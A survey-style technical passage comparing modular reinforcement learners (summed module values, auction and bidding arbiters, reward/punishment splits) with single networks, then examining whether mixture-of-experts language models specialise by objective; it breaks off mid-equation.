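The best-known successes of summed values came from a group at Microsoft in 2017, and both involve versions of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* introduced a simplified version called Pac-Boy, in which the player moves through an 11-by-11 maze with 76 open positions. Each of 75 positions has a fruit with probability one half, and two ghosts move at random. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching a ghost gives −10. The possible arrangements of player, fruits and ghosts make about 10²⁸ states.

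Van Seijen and colleagues assigned one learner to each possible fruit and one to each ghost. A fruit learner's state is just the player's position, so it has 76 possible states. A ghost learner's state also includes its ghost's position, so it has 5,776. Both are few enough to store every value in a table, without a neural network. About 40 learners are active at the start of a game. Their summed values led to a nearly optimal policy, while two deep Q-networks and a linear learner with the same input features as the modules fell well short.

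The modules used egocentric planning with γ = 0.4, while the baselines used γ = 0.9. Laroche and colleagues later showed that the modules' performance depended heavily on this setting. When they ran the same modules at γ = 0.9, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close, dodging it perfectly each time. Its score was barely better than the linear learner's.

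At γ = 0.4 the modules did well partly because always heading for the nearest fruits happens to be a good strategy in this maze. The empathic learners did almost as well at γ = 0.9, even though each had only a partial view. The agnostic learners beat the deep Q-network but rarely finished a game, because random moves near a ghost are so dangerous that the penalties outweighed the value of the last few fruits.

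The low discount factor also makes the modules sensitive to noise. At γ = 0.4, a fruit ten moves away is worth only about 0.0003, which even slight noise can hide. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to every learner's reward, empathic learners at γ = 0.9 did better than the egocentric ones, even when the empathic learners' noise had 100 times the variance.

A smaller experiment in the same paper helps separate the effect of the training target from that of the architecture. It used a 5-by-5 grid with five fruits and trained a network to predict exact values calculated for 1,000 states. One target was the best achievable discounted reward, which depends on the best order for collecting the fruits. The other was the egocentric sum, Σ γ^dᵢ, where dᵢ is the distance to fruit i, which ignores the order. An agent with perfect knowledge of the first target does much better than one with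 perfect knowledge of the second. But after training on only 1,000 examples, the network did better with the second target, because it learned that simpler target much more accurately. This was true even when the network had a single output for the total, and giving it a separate output for each fruit sped up learning further. A monolithic model can therefore get part of the benefit by learning the modules' easier target, but it also has the same weakness, since performance collapsed as γ approached 1.

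### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of training the same network. The task was to collect five fruits placed among ten possible locations on a 10-by-10 grid. The network had one shared hidden layer of 250 units, a set of four action values for each location, and a final layer that added these up. One method, the ordinary deep Q-network, trained only the total. The other, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), trained each location's values on that location's own reward. The researchers tuned the step size and discount factor for each method, and HRA clearly did better.

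This difference came from the training signal, since the network's size and structure were the same. HRA worked best with agnostic planning. Structure mattered in a second test, where the researchers cut the connections between each location's values and the irrelevant inputs. The cuts improved HRA but made the ordinary Q-network worse.

On Ms. Pac-Man itself, the results were spectacular for the time.

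| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier published result | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, a standard deep learning method | 2,423 | 589 |

The researchers also trained A3C themselves on similar preprocessed input that gave the position of each object, using 800 million frames compared with about 150 million for HRA. But HRA had much more help. For each position on the game's four maps, it learned a separate table of values for reaching that position, about 1,800 tables in all, and it used a position's table when an object was there. It also had hand-set values for each type of object and two special exploration mechanisms. A version that memorised successful sequences of moves reached the maximum score of 999,990, but this is weak evidence of general skill because the game always starts the same way.

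These results show that splitting up the reward lets a designer build in a great deal of knowledge about the game, but they don't show how much of HRA's lead came from separation alone. The fruit test is better evidence for that because it used identical networks, though its task was much easier.

### When one module's numbers are larger

An early version of HRA reached about 10,000 points and then got worse as training continued. Each pellet counted for 10 and each ghost for −1,000. Early in a level, the combined value of the many pellets could balance the ghosts, but when only a few were left, the ghost values determined every move and the player stopped finishing levels. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the combined value of everything that scores points to a range from 0 to 1, and reducing the ghost multiplier to −10. The last pellet can then influence the player's moves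 as much as a full board. The weight on each pellet now depends on how many remain, so the values are no longer added with fixed weights.

Multiplying all of one learner's rewards by 10 does not change its own best policy, but it can change which action an arbiter chooses by adding up the learners' values. Suppose a food learner values moving towards food at 0.8 and moving away at 0.5, while a predator learner values the same moves at −0.2 and −0.1. The totals are 0.6 and 0.4, so the agent moves towards the food. If the predator learner's rewards are multiplied by 10, its values become −2 and −1, the totals become −1.2 and −0.5, and the agent moves away.

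Simpkins and Isbell tested this in a small grid world with a rabbit, food and a wolf. One module got a reward of 1 for eating and lost 0.1 for every step without food. The other lost 1 for being caught and gained 0.1 for every step survived. When they multiplied the second module's rewards by 10, GM-Sarsa settled at a clearly lower score. So learning values under the arbiter's true policy corrects the planning error, but the sum still depends on how each module's rewards are scaled.

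A single network trained on the same rescaled sum would have the same problem, since the factor of 10 is a weight. But someone designing a single reward has to think about the weights. When different people write the modules, the weights may come from units that nobody compared.

Simpkins and Isbell describe a 2006 result by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas that adapts Arrow's theorem on voting. It shows that, with three or more actions, no arbiter can simultaneously handle every possible set of modules, follow them when they all agree, compare two actions without regard to a third, ignore the scale of each module's values, and prevent one module from always determining the choice. Adding up the values makes the choice depend on their scale.

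Simpkins and Isbell's method, Arbi-Q, uses an arbiter with its own reward to learn which module to follow in each state, then takes that module's preferred action. It never adds the modules' values together, so their scales don't matter. In the rabbit world, it scored about as well as GM-Sarsa when the modules' rewards were comparable, and it didn't get worse when one module's rewards grew tenfold. It also worked equally well with modules trained by Q-learning, again because it doesn't add their values. Bidding methods such as W-learning, covered in the next section, also follow one module at a time.

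Arbi-Q had an advantage in this test because its arbiter trained on the same score used to compare the methods. It also brings back part of the original problem, because someone has to write a single reward that balances food against safety, and the arbiter has to learn over the full state unless the designer finds a way to simplify its view. In the rabbit world, the arbiter chooses between two modules in each of 15,625 states, while a single learner chooses among four moves, so the arbiter's table is half the size. Because the arbiter always follows one module's first choice, it can't pick a compromise that is every module's second choice.

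## Where have modular reinforcement learners beaten a single network?

A modular learner that added up separately learned values beat a single network in the food-and-water grid, although this method can go badly wrong. Researchers have since reported similar wins with other tasks and other arbiters. In several of these experiments, a simple improvement to the single network removed most of the modules' advantage.

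### One life in a grid

Dulberg and colleagues gave each agent a single run of 30,000 steps with no restarts, so it had to learn while its food and water ran down. The agent started in the middle of the grid and saw only a three-by-three patch of cells. Each resource thinned out so quickly away from its corner that the agent could see almost none of it from its starting position, so it had to wander before it could learn much.

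Both designs explored by making a random move with probability ε and otherwise taking the move with the highest value. The researchers lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over a period that they varied from 1 to 10,000 steps. With the shortest period, an agent makes only about 300 random moves in the whole run. The single network did better with longer periods. The modular agent did about equally well at every setting, and with the shortest period it matched or beat the best single networks.

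The size of the modules' lead depends on how well the single network's exploration is tuned. With a long enough exploration period, the single network came close. The modules' clearest benefit here is that they don't need this tuning. They also reached stable levels sooner, while the single network first overshot its targets.

In another test, halfway through each run, the researchers fixed the fourth resource level at 20, far above any level the networks had encountered. Across 50 runs of each design, the modular agents kept the other three levels steady, while the single networks lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

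The single network's reward formula, which takes the square root of the summed fourth powers of all the shortfalls, may explain part of this result. The stuck level is 15 away from its target, which adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum. Suppose the other three levels are each 1 unit short. Before the change, with the fourth level on target, restoring one of them earned a reward of √3 − √2, or about 0.32. Afterwards it earned √50,628 − √50,627, or about 0.002, roughly 140 times less. A module's reward for the same unit is 1 in both cases. A single network trained on the sum of the modules' rewards would still have received the full reward for restoring the other three levels, so the test doesn't show how much of the robustness came from having separate networks.

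The discount factor of 0.5 was tuned for the single network, but it may have helped the modules too, because a low value makes the waiting trap less likely.

A follow-up from the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to changing environments and to more needs. The modular agents coped better with the changes and kept their levels under control as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes both results to exploration that arises inside the agent and to more efficient representations.

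### Exploration through rivalry

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one module exploits what it has learned, the others explore. Suppose the water module has learned the way to its corner and the food module has learned nothing yet. When water runs low, the water module's strong preference determines the moves, and the food module gets data from cells it had no basis for choosing. A module trained with Q-learning can learn from moves that another module chose, so all four modules learn from every trip.

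A single network also goes to the water when its supply is low, so ordinary trips can't fully explain the difference. The difference probably comes from moves that one combined estimate would never have picked, such as those made when half-trained modules favor different actions. This kind of exploration also continues, because modules still disagree whenever their needs differ. A schedule for ε ends at a fixed step, and if the food moves later, a single network has only its remaining 1% of random moves to find it again.

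The second cause is that each module learns a simpler function. The food module's reward depends only on food, so the module can learn to ignore most of its input. The single network has to represent how every combination of levels changes the value of every move, and the number of combinations grows quickly as needs are added. A module that ignores the fourth level should also be less disturbed when that level jumps to 20.

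These two causes have different remedies. If the single network mainly lacks exploration, a developer can add a better exploration method, such as a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The 2022 experiment used only random moves, which explore poorly when the agent has to cross several empty cells to find anything. If the single network mainly represents the problem poorly, giving it a separate value output for each need might help without requiring separate networks.

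### Separate learners for reward and punishment

A designer can also split the reward by sign, however many needs the agent has. One learner gets the positive part of each reward, max(r, 0), and another gets the negative part, min(r, 0). *A Story of Two Streams* (2019) introduced a family of Q-learning agents that work this way, with settings modelled on reward biases in psychiatric disorders, and found that some of them beat ordinary Q-learning in several artificial tasks.

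The punishment learner can use a different learning rule. Suppose an agent loses 10 points for stepping off a cliff and γ is 0.9. The ordinary rule values each move as if the agent's next move will be its best one. Walking to the edge then has a value of 0, because the agent can always walk away again. The MaxPain algorithm replaces the maximum with a minimum, so it uses the worst next move instead. Walking to the edge now has a value of −9, and one step further back the value is −8.1. These negative values let the agent take the cliff into account well before it reaches the edge.

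*On the duality of pain and pleasure processing* (2025) found that this design did better than single learners in changing grid worlds. The proposed reason is that the agent can raise some values and lower others at the same time without interference. A mood-like signal can also shift control between the two learners when conditions change. But the punishment learner estimates a quantity that the single learner doesn't, so the designs differ in their training target as well as in the number of learners.

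Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such learners have been too independent. In their method, the reward-seeking policy π⁺ takes the pain-avoiding policy π_safe as its starting point:

π⁺(a | s) ∝ π_safe(a | s) · exp(ηQ⁺(s, a)),

where Q⁺ is the reward learner's value and η sets how strongly that value counts. Suppose there are two moves, and the pain-avoiding policy gives the safe one a probability of 0.9 and the risky one 0.1. If both promise the same reward, π⁺ also picks the safe move 90% of the time. With η = 1, the risky move has to be worth about 2.2 more (the natural logarithm of 9) before π⁺ picks the two equally often. This works like a graded version of a veto. The pain-avoiding policy in turn uses π⁺ as its starting point, so each policy affects what the other learns.

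In grid worlds and simulated robot navigation, Wang and Uchibe report that their method learned more safely and stably than three others: an ordinary deep Q-network, a version that acts more randomly, and an earlier reward-and-punishment method whose two learners were largely independent. They describe its task performance as competitive. Its two learners share the early layers of a network, and the comparison with the earlier method suggests that more interaction between the learners helps. The result supports treating reward and punishment as separate signals, but it is poor evidence for using separate networks.

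### Bidding for control

An arbiter that follows one module at a time has to determine which module stands to lose the most. In W-learning, which Humphrys proposed in 1995, each module learns a W-value for each state, which estimates how much it loses when the agent follows another module. The module with the highest W-value picks the action. Suppose the water module estimates a total reward of 8 if the agent takes its action. The agent takes the food module's action instead, and the water module's reward plus its discounted value of the next state comes to 5. The water module has lost 3, so it moves its W-value for that state towards 3.

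In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026), every module outputs a move and a bid, and the module with the highest bid controls the agent for the next few steps, with ties broken at random. Each module learns from its own objective's reward minus a penalty for its bid. The penalty applies only to the winning module in the Winner-Pays version and to every module in the All-Pay version.

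Without a charge, every module would bid the maximum all the time. With one, a module should bid high only when control is worth it. Let G be the value of controlling the next few steps instead of losing the auction, b the bid, ρ the charge per unit of bid, and p the chance of winning. Compared with losing for free, a module's expected gain is

p(G − ρb) in Winner-Pays, and pG − ρb in All-Pay.

Suppose ρ is 0.1 and bids are whole numbers from 0 to 6. Control is worth 0.5 to module A and 0.2 to module B. In Winner-Pays, B has no reason to bid more than 2, because winning with a bid of 3 would bring a penalty of 0.3. A can bid 3, lose 0.3 and still gain 0.2 overall. Shabadi and Mallik prove that the module with the largest G always wins when no module bids at random and none can gain by changing only its own bid. The proof also requires that the penalty for the highest possible bid exceed the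 largest G, and that the largest G exceed the second largest by more than ρ.

In All-Pay, a predictable bid is easy to exploit, because a rival can either just beat it or save its money. With three or more modules and clear first and second places, the only stable outcome has the top two bidding at random and everyone else bidding zero. The top module then wins with probability

1 − G₂ / (2G₁),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two largest values. In the example, this is 1 − 0.2/1, or 80%. If the two are almost equal, control is close to a coin flip, but then it matters little which of them wins.

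G already accounts for the other objectives. If two requests come from the same corner, each module loses little when the other wins, so neither needs to bid much. But an auction counts only the highest bid. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge that one urgent request in a far corner can beat many slightly less urgent ones in the opposite corner, even if serving the larger group would earn more. An arbiter that adds up values would count all the requests.

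### The cat feeder

The main test simulates a robot that feeds eight moving cats on a 30-by-30 grid. A cat leaves if the robot hasn't reached it within 200 steps. The score over 2,000 steps is the number of cats fed minus the number that left, so a robot that never fed a cat would score about −80.

The single policy used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can change a policy. The auction modules used it too, with the same number of samples from the environment. Shabadi and Mallik also tried 40 combinations of settings to tune the single policy. They trained it with four different rewards:

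| Method | Average score | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| All-Pay auction | 72.5 | 4.2 |
| Single policy, objectives weighted by urgency | 51.8 | 14.3 |
| Winner-Pays auction | 49.4 | 4.2 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 | 2.4 |
| Single policy, extra reward for approaching the nearest cat | −14.2 | 41.9 |
| Single policy, extra reward for approaching the cat due to leave first | −47.6 | 1.5 |
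| Single policy, no extra reward | −51.6 | 5.3 |

The urgency-weighted reward gives each cat a weight proportional to 1 divided by its remaining time, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. For example, two cats with 1 and 4 steps left get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. This change raised the single policy's score by 103 points, which brought it level with Winner-Pays. If the auctions had been compared with only the other three single policies, both would have looked far better.

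All-Pay still leads by about 21 points, which is large compared with the variation between runs. The eight modules share one network, which the program runs once per cat, marking a different cat as the target each time. The gain must therefore come from some difference between the two designs other than separate parameters.

One possible explanation for the modules' advantage is the training signal. Each step of experience gives their shared network eight training signals, one for each cat, while the single policy gets one number that doesn't identify which cat it should have approached. Another is attention pooling, a learned weighted average that compresses the positions of all the cats into a short summary. The auction modules used it, but the listed settings for the single policy don't include it. Without pooling, All-Pay averaged only 37.7, below the urgency-weighted single policy, and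 its results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 50.3).

When each All-Pay module saw only its own cat, the average recovered to 67.6 with a standard deviation of 3.8. A module can do well with very little information because the bids settle the choice between cats, whereas a single policy can't ignore the other seven. Narrow input is therefore an advantage of dividing the task, as in the fruit-collecting example. However, the results don't include a single policy with both pooling and urgency weights, so the remaining 21-point gap may overstate this advantage.

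The proofs about honest bidding may not apply to this test either, because they require the charge for the top bid to exceed the largest possible gain. That condition seems to fail with the listed settings, where the charge for the highest possible bid is 0.6 points, while feeding a cat adds 50 and losing one subtracts 50. The experiments still show that bidding matters, since the auction needed at least two bid levels to work well, and removing the charge made all the modules overbid and lowered the score.

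### Batteries and spaceships

In a second version, the robot has a battery that lasts 50 moves, three charging stations drift around the grid, and cats have priorities from 1 to 4. Here the charging module is separate from the cat modules, with a different objective and no shared parameters. All-Pay had a priority-weighted score of 194.6 and ran out of power 0.07 times per episode on average. The single policy scored 111.9 and ran out 3.8 times.

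This comparison is weaker than the first one. The single policy learned from an unweighted sum, although the first test had shown how much urgency weights could help. Its reward subtracted 50 points for every cat that left and only 10 for an empty battery. The auction had handwritten rules for charging. The charging module could bid only when the robot had at most eight moves to spare beyond the trip to the nearest station, and any positive bid was raised by 2 once the battery was half empty. A single policy with similar help might have kept its battery charged too.

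Shabadi and Mallik also tested two Atari games in which the player shoots enemy ships, assigning one module to each ship. In Assault, the two auctions scored 577 and 556, against 359 for the single policy. But the modules nearly always bid zero, so the program chose between them almost at random. The auction is therefore very unlikely to have caused the gain, and Shabadi and Mallik suggest that dividing the reward by ship may have been enough to produce it. In Air-Raid, the auctions scored about 3,900 and the single policy 3,549 with a standard deviation of 1,170, so the difference could be due to chance. Shabadi and Mallik used standard settings for the single policy in both games and didn't test urgency weights in either.

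### Modules divided by function

A network can also have separate parts without separate objectives. Staples (2026), in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, built a controller with parts for sensing, heading, memory and command. Four smaller controllers, named stabilize, avoid, approach and explore, each propose a movement, and a learned arbiter averages the proposals with weights that depend on the situation. All the parts learn from one reward, which combines points for food with penalties for collisions and for getting close to a predator. This tests the effect of the architecture without also dividing the reward, whereas most of the other experiments change both at once.

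The three controllers in the test had similar numbers of parameters and trained for 75 updates with six random seeds each. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Parameters | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect-inspired | 476,063 | −2,799 | 964 |
| Single network with memory | 464,133 | −3,778 | 628 |
| Single network without memory | 438,021 | −4,728 | 773 |

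The network without memory is a poor baseline. PPO cut back about 97% of its updates because they went too far, a sign that training had broken down. The network with memory trained as smoothly as the modular one, so it is the fairer comparison. The modular controller beat it by 979 points, about twice the standard error of that difference, which is suggestive but not conclusive with only six runs of each. The modular controller also varied more from run to run. It averaged −515 in a three-seed experiment that Staples also reports, so its score differed between the two experiments by more than twice that 979-point lead.

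None of these controllers had learned the task well. Each step within the predator's reach carries a penalty of 26 to 31 points, so a return of −2,800 suggests about 90 to 110 such steps in an episode of at most 256. The modular controller's advantage may only be that it learns faster early in training. Its training loss also included terms that encouraged the arbiter to rely on one controller at a time, which did not apply to the single networks.

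*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (2024) compared modular and single-network agents that had to combine what they saw with their own prediction of where they were. The modular agents quickly learned which of the two to trust. The single networks needed ten times the usual training to learn the right balance. The extra training also improved their performance in unfamiliar situations, but they still did worse there than the modular agents. All the agents had only one goal, so the experiment supports dividing a network by function but doesn't bear directly on conflicting objectives.

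### A gap that came from invalid actions

In *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025) simulated a recycling plant with two control jobs. The first is to choose whichever of a sorting machine's two modes keeps the materials pure. The second is to use two presses to turn the contents of five containers into bales, pressing when a container holds a whole number of bales. The modular system has one network per job, while the single network controls both and learns from the unweighted sum of the two rewards.

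The single network has more actions to learn. The pressing network has 11 actions, since it can either wait or use one of two presses on one of five containers. The single network also chooses a sorting mode, which brings its total to 22. Many of these are often impossible. When both presses are busy, for example, 20 of the 22 do not work. In the first set of runs, the simulator ignored invalid actions, so the agent wasted a step whenever it chose one. Every trained system ended up with a negative score, and the modular one did best.

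Maus and colleagues then added action masking, which removes invalid actions from the choices at each step. All the trained systems improved greatly, and the single network finished slightly ahead of the modular one. The modules' earlier lead had depended on a problem that a developer can fix in either design, since the simulator already tracks which presses are busy.

The modular system also had an advantage in training, with twice as many steps in total as the single network. The researchers trained the sorting network for 100,000 steps, froze it, and then trained the pressing network around it for another 100,000, which kept the two from disrupting each other. Every training run used the same random seed, and the ten seeds in the evaluation only tested how one trained system copes with different conditions. Training again with a different seed might have reversed the small difference.

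A handwritten rule beat all the trained systems in both conditions. It picked the sorting mode for the most common material and pressed the fullest container whenever a press was free. Neither architecture came close to the best possible performance, so the ranking could change with longer training.

### What a stronger single network leaves

| Experiment | Improvement to the single network | Modules' lead before | Modules' lead after |
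|---|---|---|---|
| Dulberg and colleagues, food and water | Longer exploration | Clear | Small or none |
| Shabadi and Mallik, All-Pay | Weights based on urgency | 124 points | 21 points |
| Shabadi and Mallik, Winner-Pays | Weights based on urgency | 101 points | −2 points |
| Maus and colleagues, recycling | Masking of invalid actions (also given to the modules) | Clear | Slightly negative |

The All-Pay auction has the best-supported lead over a strengthened baseline, and it achieved this in a system with shared parameters. Separate rewards, narrow inputs and bidding are therefore worth trying before building separate networks. The evidence that rivalry between modules helps exploration is promising, especially in environments that keep changing, but the approach still needs a test against a single network with a good exploration method.

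All these tasks are small. The food-and-water networks have about a million parameters, and the recycling networks have two hidden layers of 32 units. In McLean and colleagues' larger robot-control tests, widening a plain network was enough to match specialised designs, so some of these leads might also shrink with larger networks.

Whether or not it scores higher, an auction lets the program add a cat without retraining, by running another copy of the same policy. Shabadi and Mallik went from eight cats to fourteen this way. The robot had no extra time, so the least-served cat in each episode got an average of 4.1 meals instead of 8.2, but the robot still served every cat.

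## Do mixture-of-experts models separate objectives?

Many large language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are mixtures of experts. Their developers don't normally give the experts separate objectives, so the models' success isn't strong evidence for modular design. The experts may still divide the work by objective, depending on how the router learns to use them.

### Inside the layer

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, experts replace some or all of the feed-forward layers, and the attention layers stay as they are.

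Let x be the list of numbers that represents a token when it reaches such a layer. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix to get a score sᵢ for each expert. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ),

where the sum covers only the k chosen experts. All the others get a weight of 0. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer's output is

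y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

Suppose the router scores four experts 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token, and k is 2. The first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73E₁(x) + 0.27E₂(x). The model never computes the other two experts' outputs, so adding experts adds parameters but hardly any computation. Training on this token updates only the two experts that processed it, the router and the shared layers.

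Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn almost nothing. Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, saw this happen within 100 training steps, when most layers were sending nearly every token to a single expert. Developers usually prevent it with a load-balancing loss,

L = n Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. If a router with k = 1 uses four experts equally, L is 1. If it sends every token to the first expert with an average probability of 0.7, L is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. Training adds a small multiple of L, often 0.01, to the loss for predicting text.

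Load balancing controls how many tokens each expert gets, but not which ones. A router that picked experts at random would balance the load without separating the objectives.

### From subtasks to capacity

Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). They wanted a gate to assign different cases to different networks, so that learning one subtask would interfere less with what another network had learned. The survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes each expert in these classical models as handling its own region of the possible inputs.

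The aim later shifted to making models larger. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues used experts to scale a language model to 137 billion parameters, according to *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025). Developers now use experts mainly to add parameters without adding computation per token, and treat whether the experts also reduce interference as a secondary question.

### Sparse and dense models on equal budgets

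Wael trained three small models on the same text. The sparse model had four experts per layer and used two for each token. The other two were dense, one matching the sparse model's active parameter count and the other its total parameter count.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same active parameters | 14.9 million | 14.9 million | 1.655 |
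| Mixture of experts | 21.1 million | 14.8 million | 1.579 |
| Dense, same total parameters | 21.1 million | 21.1 million | 1.561 |

The mixture-of-experts model beat the dense model that used about as much compute per token, but lost to the dense model with the same total number of parameters. As training went on, it extended its lead over the first and came closer to matching the second. The ranking was the same with all three random seeds.

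Larger studies also find that extra inactive parameters help. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li and colleagues kept computation per token fixed and increased the experts' total parameters to as much as 128 times the number active on each token, and performance kept improving. They also tried adding an expert that was always active, which might have handled knowledge common to all inputs, but it did not help and often made results worse.

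If the total training computation is fixed instead, halving the active parameters allows training on twice as many tokens, because training takes roughly 6 × (active parameters) × (tokens) operations. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that sparser models reached a lower loss at every training budget they tried, provided that total size could grow. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in new runs. For a budget of 10²² operations, Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 88.6 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts per layer has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 136.9 billion tokens.

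Limited memory makes the choice harder, because all the experts have to be stored. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion total parameters using the same amount of computation. The versions with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense version and needed 36% and 61% less computation per token, respectively. This is consistent with Wael's result, because Wael trained every model on the same text, so the larger dense model used more computation. Ludziejewski and colleagues instead used the computation saved per token to train the sparse models on more text.

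From more than 280 training runs, Ludziejewski and colleagues estimated the best number of experts for different budgets. One expert means a dense model.

| Training operations | 24 GB of memory | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Dense models outperform mixture-of-experts models when memory is tight and the training budget is large. A small model has then already trained on plenty of text, so it probably gains more from using all its parameters on every token than from training on more text.

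Researchers disagree about whether the best degree of sparsity changes with model size. In the equal-resource study, Li and colleagues found that the best active share was about 20% at both 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Abnar and colleagues found that larger models should be sparser, as did *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which draws on 446 experiments. Li and colleagues suspect that Abnar and colleagues' larger models had too little training. They also conjecture that 20% works best because it encourages experts to specialise, but leave that for future work.

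The experts need not have separated anything resembling an objective to produce any of these results. The sparse models gained from extra parameters, extra text or both, and division alone made performance worse in *Slicing and Dicing*.

### Better at facts than at reasoning

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) tested what the extra parameters are good for. In one task, models memorised a phone book of random five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. The largest phone book that a model could recall with at least 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, even when only 2 of 64 experts were active. A mixture with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many.

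In the other task, models had to find the shortest path between two points in an unfamiliar network of 50 points. Making the model wider helped consistently, but adding experts helped little. This is partly because, with total parameters fixed, more experts means narrower layers. If a dense layer of width m has about m² parameters, K experts with the same total can each have a width of only m/√K, so each of 64 experts would be an eighth as wide as the dense layer. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a one-layer model needs a minimum width to determine whether a two-step path connects two points. With enough experts, the sparse model falls below that width while the dense model can still solve the problem.

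The same pattern appeared in models trained on ordinary text and mathematics. Mixture-of-experts models did about as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters on questions about world knowledge, but worse on common sense and mathematics.

More experts can reduce reasoning performance. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. Adding experts while holding the width and the number of active experts constant steadily lowered the training loss and improved answers to trivia questions, but scores on school mathematics problems sometimes rose and then fell. Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, which works out to roughly 6 billion parameters here. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation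 at test time removed the effect.

Abnar and colleagues likewise found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same training loss. But in their tests, writing out intermediate steps helped mixture-of-experts models more than it helped dense models with a similar number of active parameters, so extra computation may make up for some of this weakness.

Mixture-of-experts models have their clearest advantage in lookup, where a router can send a name to an expert that stores the matching number. Weighing two objectives against each other isn't this kind of lookup, so a system with conflicting objectives wouldn't obviously share that advantage.

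### What the experts specialise in

For *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model write a label for each of several hundred experts, then checked the labels on new text. Many experts performed narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Such an expert is active in a single domain but handles only part of it. Some researchers describe experts as specialists in subjects such as biology or code, and others as processors of particular words or grammatical patterns, but the paper argues that both descriptions miss what experts usually do.

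*RouterInterp* (2026) found less specialization. For each expert, the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose it were spread over many unrelated topics. Herbst and colleagues instead looked for text on which an expert had a large effect on the model's internal representation, because a router can choose an expert that then contributes almost nothing. An expert may therefore receive a wide variety of tokens but have most of its effect on a few kinds.

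Specialisation by language also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly routers used each expert for Hebrew and for English. The routers in a Qwen model used 56.2% of experts measurably more for one language than for the other, but those in a Nemotron model did so for only about a quarter.

The most detailed evidence comes from the individual units, or neurons, inside the experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. For each domain they picked the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most, counting both a neuron's own activity and the weight its expert received. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different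 domains and about 6% expected for random sets.

These specialised neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also served other domains. On average, 13% to 23% of experts held an unusually large share of a given domain's neurons, and routers used those experts more for that domain than for others. This explains how routing can favour some experts for a domain even though no expert serves only that domain. The neurons also varied with format, as the sets for multiple-choice questions and for free writing on the same kind of content overlapped by only about 35%.

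All these measures track differences between texts. They would give the same results whether or not two domains required opposing updates, so they can't show that experts form in response to conflict. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that we shouldn't expect routing to match human categories, presumably including "helpful" and "harmless", unless training includes an explicit objective for it.

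### Routing by task

Developers can add a training loss that rewards routing tokens by task. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares training with this extra loss to training with the ordinary loss, alone or with load balancing. With the extra loss, most of a task's tokens went to one expert, while without it they were scattered over many. Accuracy was about the same in all three cases, though typically slightly higher with task routing when there were more experts.

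In theory, separate routing should reduce gradient conflict. A token's gradient for an expert's parameters is multiplied by that expert's weight gᵢ. If tasks A and B have weights gᵢᴬ and gᵢᴮ, the inner product of their gradients over all the experts is

Σ gᵢᴬ gᵢᴮ (hᵢᴬ · hᵢᴮ),

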